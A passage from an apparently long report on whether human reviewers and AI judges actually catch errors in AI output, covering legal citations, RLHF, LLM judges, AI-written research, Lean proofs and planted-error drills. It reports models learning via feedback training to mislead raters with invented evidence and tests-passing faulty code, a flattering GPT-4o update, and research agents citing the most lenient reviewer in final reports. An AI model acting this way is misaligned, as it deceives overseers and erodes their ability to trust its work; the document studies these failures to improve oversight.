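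The first lawyer thought he was checking the cases when he asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were. He could have looked them up in a legal database in a few minutes without any special skill, so this failure differs from that of a radiologist who can't see a tumour. The signature had the same legal weight as if somebody had read every page.

The fine received worldwide publicity, but people continued to file invented citations. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions dealing with material made up by AI tools. Many involved people representing themselves, who may not have known that chatbots invent cases. We can't calculate an error rate from this total because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI, and the total leaves out inventions that the courts missed.

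Courts have a second check that most offices lack, because the opposing side has a strong interest in finding false citations and the time and training to look for them. This check can work even if the first lawyer's signature was a formality. If neither side has a lawyer, the judge or a clerk has to check the citations.

### Reviewers who stopped something

Successful reviews probably get less attention than failures, because a rejected harmful change makes little news. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident in which the maintainer of a software project refused a harmful code change.

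Green also cites a success. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a program that estimates risk to help decide which families to investigate, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of its errors. One plausible reason is that they had information about the family that didn't depend on the score. Someone who approves a shell command in the middle of another task, or signs 50 denials in a minute, has no comparable information to check the machine's answer against.

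## Studies of reviewers judging outputs they cannot easily check

A social worker who knows a family may notice that its risk score is wrong. Someone judging a long program or a research plan often has no such independent knowledge, and may read every word without being able to tell whether the output is good. Reading more carefully won't help much, so a conscientious rating can be as uninformative as a careless one.

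### Ratings as training material

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, and a standard formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

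P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores. The scores reflect the truth only as far as the raters can recognise it.

Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers, 30% of obviously wrong answers and 80% of wrong answers that sound convincing. If a model is right half the time and its mistakes are obvious, raters approve 60% of its answers. If training makes those mistakes convincing, approval rises to 85% although the model is still right only half the time, and the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 25% to 47%. If its mistakes had stayed obvious, the model would have had to be right 92% of the time to reach 85% approval.

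In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages or its solutions to programming problems. Training on human feedback made the models better at convincing people but no more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Some trained models supported wrong answers with invented evidence, or wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. The models were small by today's standards, and people with more time would have caught more errors.

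A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, and OpenAI released it.

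Users can prefer flattery even when it is bad for them. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model rated its answers as better and trusted it more. They also became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. A developer who trains a model on such ratings will get more flattery, even if people give the ratings honestly.

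### Raters who ask a language model

Some people who are asked for their own judgement use a language model instead. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers used one for a paid summarising task. Peer reviewers are supposed to be experts giving their own opinion, but the company Pangram's AI-text detector classified about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-written. Pangram sells the detector, and detectors make mistakes.

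When raters copy a model's answers, their ratings look more reliable than they are. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree on 68% of them if their mistakes are unrelated. If both copy the same model, which is also right 80% of the time, they will agree on every question. A manager who monitors quality by comparing raters would see a large improvement, even though the ratings are no more accurate.

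Raters who make their own judgement before seeing an AI's can still be misled. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Irger and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI system's estimate. The experts gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates when these matched their own initial errors.

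### AI judges and the agreement score

Many researchers openly use a language model as a judge because it can score thousands of answers cheaply. They usually have people score a small sample too, and report how well the model and the people agree. The percentage of matching verdicts is a poor measure of this agreement. If 5% of outputs are faulty, a judge that passes everything will agree with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0 for this judge.

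A small sample also contains few faults. Among 100 randomly chosen outputs, about five would be faulty, and if the judge caught four of the five, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. To estimate a catch rate of around 80% to within ten points, people would need about 60 faulty outputs. They would have to label about 1,200 outputs to find that many, unless they planted the faults themselves.

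In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) uses simulations to show that a high agreement score, even from a large sample, doesn't make it safe to run significance tests on an LLM judge's scores. On rating scales such as 1 to 5, the risk of a false positive was highest for several common measures of agreement when they were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers call "almost perfect". The risk returned to the intended level only above 0.99. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher kappa lowered the risk but didn't remove it.

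Suppose two chatbots give equally good answers, but the judge adds 0.2 points to the second one's scores because its answers are longer. A researcher has the judge score 500 answers from each chatbot and tests the difference at the 5% level. If human scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the results are as follows:

| | Noisy judge | Precise judge |
|---|---|---|
| Typical random error in a score | 1 point | 0.3 points |
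| Correlation with human scores | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Chance of a false "significant" difference | 61% | 86% |

The precise judge agrees better with people but is more likely to mislead the researcher, because it has less random error to obscure its bias.

Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. People score a random sample of each chatbot's answers, and the researcher calculates the average difference between their scores and the judge's, then adjusts the judge's overall averages by that amount. With this correction, even a biased judge can save a lot of human work. With 50 human scores per chatbot, the precise judge's corrected comparison would have a typical error of about 0.09 points, compared with 0.20 for the human scores alone.

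How much it saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's:

value of each human label = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − share of items labelled))

If people label 50 of 500 items and ρ² is 0.4, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 78 human labels alone. Arawjo advises against using a judge with ρ² below 0.2 and considers one worthwhile once ρ² reaches 0.4. His software requires at least 15 human labels to make the correction, which is a minimum rather than a recommended number. The labelled items must be a random sample.

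Reporting an agreement score can become a formality. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a researcher combines several judges, sets aside a validation sample and has two people score a random subset. The combined judge reaches "substantial agreement" with them, yet the study produces a highly significant result that is false. The term "substantial agreement" comes from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, who called their divisions "clearly arbitrary", much as Fisher had called the 5% significance level "convenient". Software engineering guidelines now call for agreement scores, and an author can report one without changing anything in the analysis.

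Arawjo's simulations included severe biases, so they don't show how often published studies are wrong. The correction also has a more basic limit, because it treats human scores as the truth. If people rate convincing errors highly, as in Wen's experiment, a corrected AI judge will too.

### Choosing between research proposals

Proposals for AI safety research are particularly hard to judge because nobody has done the work yet and the risks often involve future systems. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

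Before the discussions, researchers in different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time. Agreement reached 68% only in comparisons where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong worked out that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

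To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgements in which the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the 92 remaining choices. A stricter comparison gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. Both figures describe unusually clear cases. For an ordinary pair of proposals, one researcher's preference was almost no help in predicting another's.

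The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and nearly all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun of the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it, so general progress in AI had not obviously helped.

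Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions, which implies that it was right on only about 23% of the 18 pairs that addressed the same question. On these same-question pairs, the models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. A known bias like this is easier to fix than a lack of knowledge, and the models improved by 17 percentage points on those pairs when Baig and colleagues removed the question.

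TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who could all be wrong about which project would succeed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring success by comparing AI-written proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals slightly lower for presentation but much lower for expected success, so a reviewer who relies on presentation would overrate them. But expected success is still an opinion, and nobody carried out the AI proposals to see what they would have found.

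### Papers written by AI agents

Completed research gives reviewers more to examine, but ordinary peer review is a weak check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. This was better than chance, but not by a wide margin. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have disagreed on 37.5% of them, and three quarters of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

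A developer can exploit this by submitting many AI-written papers and announcing only the one that gets in. Trehan and Chopra (2026) disclosed in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* that three of their four attempts to have AI agents produce a paper failed. A conference for AI-written research accepted the fourth after reviews by three AI systems and one person. One AI reviewer gave it the top score and found "no significant weaknesses", while the other two and the human reviewer called it a borderline accept. All three AI reviewers reported the maximum confidence of 5, and the human reported 3.

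Kirgis and colleagues used better-qualified reviewers. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the submissions, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their initial ideas resembled the authors' own. But they rejected promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would work. The expert called this "a huge leap". A reviewer who checked only whether the code ran and the numbers matched would have missed the problem.

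The experts knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues reran one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. Newer models may do better, although *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI, a research group, sets for its employees on tasks from the group's own work.

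The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same criticisms as the experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and in their final reports they cited the most lenient outside reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the strict reviewer may not have been a good judge either, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) has a related weakness, because its AI reviewers rated five AI-written papers but nobody compared their standards with human decisions.

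Experts can also lack the evidence they need to check an output. Hugie and colleagues watched ten biologists use Claude Science, an AI agent for scientific analysis, on their own images of tissue. To check whether the agent has drawn cell boundaries correctly, a biologist wants to zoom in and compare them with the original image, but none of the 75 visualisations the agent produced over the ten sessions was interactive. Four biologists opened the images in a separate viewer instead, and one needed 24 minutes to get a working view after the first attempt failed. All ten made a real effort to check, but Hugie and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the biologists missed.

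### Proofs that software can check

Mathematicians can leave much more of the checking to software. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the claim, the definitions and the proof in a formal language, and a program verifies that each step follows from the ones before. Lean checks the whole argument, whereas Statcheck checks only the arithmetic behind a p value. A convincing style doesn't help a faulty proof pass, so a model rewarded only for proofs that Lean accepts can't earn rewards by impressing a human rater.

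However, Lean can't check whether a theorem says what its author meant to prove. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and subtraction stops there, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who used these numbers for a company's income and costs could prove that the company never makes a loss. The proof would be correct, but the claim wouldn't describe the company's accounts. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

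In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-produced, computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The result solves half of a famous prize problem. The software settled whether the steps were valid, but whether the theorem resolves the physicists' question depends on the definition of a quantum theory it uses. A definition that allows a theory in which nothing ever happens could make the theorem easy to prove and nearly worthless.

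*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that a committee of five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it in November, but objected that the earlier human research it relies on hadn't received proper credit. Proof checkers don't check whether earlier research is properly credited.

Chemists have tried the same division of labour outside mathematics. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) had two AI agents work on four problems, such as how quickly a cup of coffee cools. The agents proposed assumptions and derived an answer, and Lean checked the derivation. A person then read only the assumptions and the conclusion, which made up about 13% of the lines across the eight proofs, usually around 30 lines out of 300.

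Those lines can change the answer. In one problem, someone draws ten balls from a box of 50, finds that all ten are black, and wants to know the probability that the next is black. In similar boxes the share of black balls averages 75%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. With a common choice of probability distribution, the answer is about 84% if each ball goes back into the box and 82% if it stays out. Lean would accept a valid proof of either answer, and choosing between them requires knowing how the balls were drawn.

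Both agents solved all four problems, but these had fairly simple answers, and nobody tested whether the reviewer would notice a planted false assumption. The reviewer also has to be able to read Lean. Still, the human review doesn't seem to have been a formality, since in seven of the eight cases the work went through review more than once, even though Lean had already accepted the proof each time.

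## Trials of ways to make reviewers look

Most AI outputs can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks proofs, so a person still has to read them and decide whether to accept them. Researchers have tried several ways to help reviewers do this better. If a remedy only makes reviewers more suspicious, they will catch more errors but also reject more sound outputs, so a better remedy would help them distinguish sound outputs from faulty ones.

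### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI's answer first may use it as a starting point and look mainly for evidence that supports it. If they have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, they should have something to compare it with. Psychologists call this kind of requirement cognitive forcing.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system described as 96% accurate. The advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something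 was wrong. Half the participants saw the advice before answering. The others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

Judging before seeing the advice made no difference overall. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52% right and those who saw the advice first got 65%. The reported spread of scores implies a 95% interval of about −2 to 27 points for this gap, so the trial is weak evidence that judging first did harm and better evidence that it didn't provide the expected protection.

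The initial answers of participants who judged first stayed about as accurate throughout, and from the second block on they were more accurate than the final answers. In the last block the AI's advice was always wrong, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. These participants also became less confident in their initial answers as the AI got worse, perhaps because they took the growing disagreement as a sign of their own mistakes. Only six of the 48 participants reported noticing the AI's decline before the researchers asked about it directly.

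A hospital could still use those initial answers to monitor the AI. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. The two will agree on 70% of cases when the AI is 90% accurate, but on only 25% when it is always wrong. Someone who tracked the agreement rate would see the system failing even if the doctors didn't. But this works only if doctors take the first answer seriously, and a busy doctor may click anything to make the advice appear.

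In another large study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose a wider range of skin diseases. Some participants answered before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others saw it first, then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy didn't differ detectably between the two orders in either group, although the physicians' results were too imprecise to rule out a gap of several percentage points.

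Order did seem to affect how many participants deferred to the AI. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were wrong on every case the AI got wrong. Showing the AI's suggestion first raised the share of deferential participants by 19 percentage points among physicians who read explanations written by a language model. It also raised the share by about 8 points among the public, but that increase wasn't significant after statistical adjustment.

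This measure is crude for the physicians, whose first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would get both of any two cases wrong 78% of the time, and could easily be classed as deferential. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about the published study, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors "depends on thinking for themselves first". The accuracy figures in the preprint don't support a claim that strong.

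When an AI system is better than its users, it may even help to show its answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs. The doctors scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave a second opinion, and 75% with ordinary resources. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, but the AI-first group did 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so following it was usually wise. The researchers didn't plant errors in the AI's answers, so the trial can't show which order helps doctors catch them.

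The doctors could also influence the AI. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should withhold their own diagnoses until the AI has answered.

*First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of customer reviews, found that order mattered more. Summaries had the most influence when they were negative and came before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion. Perhaps judging first helps when people have evidence they trust, and helps less when they doubt their own ability, as many of the heart-sound participants did.

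*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people who read descriptions of medical consultations were averse to diagnostic AI unless the doctor made an independent assessment before looking at its output. Patients of the doctors in the heart-sound trial would have had little reason to be reassured by that order. A hospital that advertises it without measuring the catch rate is asking for procedural trust.

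### Nudges in the display

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a warning or a more detailed display, that leaves people free to decide. It costs much less than a second reviewer.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, compared several ways of displaying AI advice. With one display, participants rejected 44% of the wrong advice and 32% of the correct advice. With another, they rejected 35% and 23%. With both displays, they rejected wrong advice about 12 percentage points more often than correct advice, so the display changed how often they followed the AI but hardly affected how well they spotted its mistakes.

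The reported figures imply that the advice was right about three quarters of the time. At that rate, participants responded correctly to the advice 62% of the time with the first display and 67% with the second. A company that looked only at this overall figure would choose the second display and catch fewer errors. Trials of nudges therefore need to report both how often people reject correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

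### Planting errors in the queue

Planted errors can keep reviewers alert as well as measure their performance. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. Choose an error that matters and that a competent reviewer should notice.
2. Assess the risk, and decide whether to plant the error in real work or in a training exercise.
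3. Insert it without warning and record whether the reviewer reports it.
4. Tell the reviewer afterwards and correct any harm the error has caused.
5. Respond to repeated misses with a warning, then training. If many people fail, change the system or stop using it.

An organisation can create the errors for a drill by hand or instruct a language model to give a convincing wrong answer. Hunter and colleagues compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. They warn that employees may become anxious about being tricked, reject too much good advice, or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. They rule out drills in live nuclear command. Their paper describes how a drill should work but doesn't test one.

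Airports have used a similar method for years. Threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, bomb or other weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener gets feedback on whether they found it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many of these images to retrain and pass a test before they resume work. Because the weapon exists only in the picture, a miss doesn't put anything dangerous on the plane. It's harder to plant an error safely in an email that a doctor is about to send to a patient.

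Screeners can learn to recognise the planted weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images with planted weapons, all from one European airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe or lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images where the computer had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, but only 8% where it had added the weapon to a bag.

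Screeners at that airport found 88% of the planted weapons. If they found all of the unrealistic 34%, they found about 82% of the rest, which would be a better estimate of the share of real weapons they would catch. A screener who learned to look for badly placed pictures instead of weapons could keep a high score and be of little use. People reviewing AI outputs could likewise learn that planted errors always arrive on Monday or come from the same short list.

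Planted errors can also improve detection. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and many attempts to fix this have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that making people wait before answering didn't help, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Studies of a second searcher gave mixed results. The finding about waiting suggests that a forced delay before the "approve" button may not help much either.

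In their own first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary screens contained a T. Adding 50 screens with a known target, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the targets on the ordinary screens, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Grouping the extra screens in one block or scattering them among the others made no clear difference, though the block version also included some screens without a target. With either version, students spent about 8% longer on screens without a target.

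Later experiments suggest that the benefit depends on what testers plant. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often on the extra screens. Eye tracking showed that they directed their attention towards items that looked like the planted target, rather than inspecting more items. If a company only plants commands that delete files, its programmers may get better at noticing deletions but not commands that leak a password.

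Measuring individual reviewers with planted errors also takes time. If a reviewer handles 200 items a day and one in 100 contains a planted error, it will take 30 working days to collect the 60 or so results needed for a reasonable estimate. If real errors occur in one item in 1,000, the reviewer will spend much more time catching planted errors than real ones, because planted errors will be ten times as common.

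### Asking less often about more

Another approach is to save the reviewer's attention for decisions that matter. A system can let an agent list files or run tests without asking, but require approval before it deletes a database. It can put mildly risky changes somewhere the user can undo them, because people don't have to catch a mistake in advance if they can undo it later. It can also group related actions, so that a programmer reviews one finished change instead of forty commands.

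The sorting has to be good, because reviewers can't catch what they never see:

overall catch rate = share of harmful actions sent to the reviewer × reviewer's catch rate for those actions

If the sorting sends 80% of harmful actions to a reviewer who catches 60% of those, the overall catch rate is 48%, much better than the 13.6% Anthropic's testers managed when asked about everything. If the sorting sends only 20% of harmful actions, the overall rate drops to 12%, slightly worse than the testers' rate. Choosing what to send also takes judgement, and reviewers in an earlier study agreed only moderately about which agent actions were risky.

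Most of the evidence for asking reviewers less often is indirect. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual commands, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. Neither finding shows that the same people would catch more if the system asked them less often. A company could test this by randomly assigning programmers to frequent or infrequent requests and comparing the share of planted actions each group catches.

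The closest experiment compares a few human decisions with none. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out complete social science studies using four sets of population data. In one version, a researcher had to approve the research question, then the method for establishing cause and effect, and finally publication, while fixed code prepared the data and did the statistics. In the other version, the model did everything without needing approval. Experts found a critical failure, such as an invented reference or an unsupported conclusion, in 16 of 100 runs of the first version and 72 of 100 runs of the second.

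This comparison combines the effects of human decisions and fixed code. Zhu and colleagues separated them in another 80 runs, with 20 runs for each combination:

| Share of runs with a critical failure | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code handles the data | 20% | 35% |
| The model writes its own code | 45% | 70% |

Human decisions reduced failures by 20 percentage points on average, but there were so few runs that the 95% interval is roughly 0 to 40 points.

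The scoring also favoured the versions with human decisions. If the researcher refused to approve a flawed study, the run counted as a success. That makes sense because a check is meant to stop bad work, but a researcher who refused everything would have had a failure rate of zero. The experts weren't told which version they were grading, but a run that ended in a refusal could only have come from a version with human decisions. In the main experiment, 35 of the 100 runs with human decisions and fixed code lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, but only 16 counted as failures. That version still did much better on the method alone, with 65 credible designs compared with 31.

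One case shows how the approvals could help. The system tried to estimate whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation, by comparing insured rural people with urban residents. This comparison works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the scheme, but the fixed code showed that their trends had already differed before the scheme started. The AI reviewers at first understated the problem and suggested repairs, but the researcher eventually refused to approve publication. The researcher had earlier had to approve the question and method before seeing the final estimates, as a reviewer of a Registered Report does, but the refusal came at the last stage and relied on a test that the code had run.

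### Replacing the reviewer with software

The case for letting software do the check is strong where it catches far more errors than people do. Anthropic's classifier, for instance, stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers mostly approved. Software doesn't get tired, and a company can test it on thousands of planted errors in an afternoon without upsetting anyone.

Somebody still has to choose the errors, so a test can't include a type of error that nobody has thought of. The software may also share blind spots with the system it checks, especially if both use the same underlying model. A test result can go out of date when a developer updates either of them. A manager who trusts a checker because it passed a test last year is still trusting a procedure, with the test in place of the reviewer.

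Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, proposes testing AI evaluators with matched answers. An expert verifies one answer, then makes copies that each contain one deliberate error. The altered copies show whether the evaluator notices errors, and the verified answer shows whether it invents faults in sound work. For each answer, the tester first asks for an ordinary evaluation, then says that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, without saying what, and finally asks for a line-by-line audit.

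In a small trial in July 2026, Lavinda tested the free version of ChatGPT on an organic chemistry result and five altered versions of it. ChatGPT found three of the five errors at first and the other two after a vague complaint from the teaching assistant. A user who doesn't know whether an answer is wrong would have to make the same complaint about sound answers. The trial included only one sound answer, and ChatGPT raised speculative concerns about it but kept the correct calculation. In another case, it noticed a mistake in the units but then got the corrected calculation wrong, so finding an error and fixing it need separate tests.

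Five errors are far too few to estimate a catch rate, and some of the altered versions contained more than one change. But including verified answers is useful for testing people as well, because it shows which reviewers reject anything that looks unusual.

### Proposals for keeping reviewers capable

When software handles the routine checks, people get only the rare and difficult ones, and have less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it applies to AI agents too, and propose changes to the software and to how organisations use it. They draw on earlier research but don't test their proposals in combination.

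Some of their proposals would make reviewers think before approving. A system could ask reviewers for their own decision first, or ask at a risky moment, "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The heart-sound trial is a reason to doubt that asking for a decision first is enough. Reviewers could also answer the question about assumptions with a stock sentence, just as authors can print a confidence interval without considering it.

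Other proposals would preserve skill and attention. Organisations would have staff regularly do the underlying task without AI, take breaks, and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. They would also stop rewarding reviewers for how much they approve, and would bar people from giving approvals they benefit from. The last two changes address reviewers' incentives, which training can't fix.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring reviewers by planting errors and recording how long they spend, how often they disagree and whether they ask for more information. They warn that employers could use the data for surveillance, and that reviewers may try to improve their numbers instead of their reviews. For example, a reviewer judged by time spent can leave a document open without reading it. It is harder to cheat on planted errors, provided that reviewers can't recognise them.

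An organisation could test unaided practice by having one group of reviewers work without AI one day a month, then comparing its catch rate with another group's after a year.

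## Theories of why an empty check survives, and how far they apply to AI

An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers catch faults can plant some and count how many they find. Few do, and some checks that catch very little have lasted for decades. Gigerenzer compares two explanations for this, rewards and mistaken beliefs. Historians, sociologists and psychologists have proposed other mechanisms, and most of these lead to testable predictions.

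### Rules for people who don't trust you

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that institutions turn to impersonal procedure, which he called mechanical objectivity, when outsiders have reason to doubt them. Gorst-Rasmussen (2026), in *Statistical Leadership of What?*, illustrates this from his own career. When he was a consultant at a Danish hospital, doctors usually took his word for it that they needed a particular analysis. He now works for the drug company Novo Nordisk. A regulator who has never met him, can't rerun the trial and knows that his employer wants the drug approved won't take his word. So companies sign their analysis plans before they learn which patients got the drug.

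If Porter is right, fields that have to persuade outsiders should adopt a fixed test before more secure fields do. Psychology fits, since educational psychologists and parapsychologists took up significance testing early while perception researchers resisted. In an older example from Gigerenzer, Isaac Newton, as master of the Royal Mint, used statistical tests on random samples of coins to check their gold content, but he used none in his scientific experiments. Gigerenzer says this was because Newton thought such tests useful for quality control but not for science. Porter's theory suggests another reason. Everyone who accepted a coin had to trust the Mint, while other scientists could repeat an experiment.

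Perception researchers and German professors eventually adopted the test too, though the professors had felt little outside pressure. Suspicion may be a better explanation of where a procedure starts than of why everyone keeps it.

The theory predicts more formal sign-offs for AI outputs that go to strangers, such as insurance decisions and court filings, than for outputs used within a small team, even when mistakes would be equally serious. The theory would be wrong if companies required as many sign-offs for both.

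### Forms detached from the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many departments, job titles and procedures because other people expect them. A hospital without the expected procedures loses support, whether or not those procedures help patients. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, so organisations cope by "decoupling", keeping the official procedure while letting staff do the work in whatever way suits it.

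They also avoid measurements that would reveal the gap. Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates. Inspectors and governing boards often cooperate by taking credentials at face value, because a real inspection implies that somebody may be incompetent or dishonest.

An empty check can survive without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan think that staff who believe in the organisation often make things work outside its official structure. A programmer might approve a colleague's change without opening it because they went through it together at lunch. Somebody who examined only the approval step would correctly call it empty but miss that the change had been reviewed.

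The theory predicts that checks turn into rituals where people can't easily judge the output, because customers who can judge it will inspect it themselves. Empty reviews should therefore be more common for research plans and welfare decisions than for code that has to run. The theory also predicts that organisations whose output is hard to judge will resist having their reviewers measured.

Airport security is a problem for that last prediction. Passengers can't tell how well a screener would find a bomb, yet at many airports EU rules require screeners to retrain if they miss too many planted pictures of weapons. Perhaps airports and regulators don't dare rely on good faith because even one bomb on a plane would be such a conspicuous failure.

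Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made a related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). He thought auditing had spread through British institutions largely because it reassures people, although it is hard to tell how well it works. Auditors usually can't judge a surgeon's or a teacher's work directly, so they check whether the hospital or school has a system for judging it, and records to prove that the system exists. When something goes wrong anyway, people ask for more auditing.

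On this view, people usually respond to a failed check by adding another one instead of testing the first. For example, California's law on insurance denials requires a qualified professional to decide, but doctors had already signed Cigna's denials. Anthropic is a counterexample, because it tested its permission prompts before replacing them as the default on most plans. Maltby rejects Power's account in *There is no such thing as audit society*, but grants that Power's 1994 paper on the subject had extraordinary success for academic work on auditing.

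### Careless methods that spread by themselves

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, show how poor methods can take over even if no researcher cheats or chooses to be careless. They simulated 100 laboratories. Each has a level of effort *e* between 1 and 100, and more effort means fewer studies. At every step, a lab starts a study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e

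In the simplest version, labs test only new hypotheses, and one in ten of those is true. Each lab has a power *W* of 80%, so it confirms a true hypothesis four times out of five. It wrongly confirms a false one with probability

α = W ÷ (1 + (1 − W) × e)

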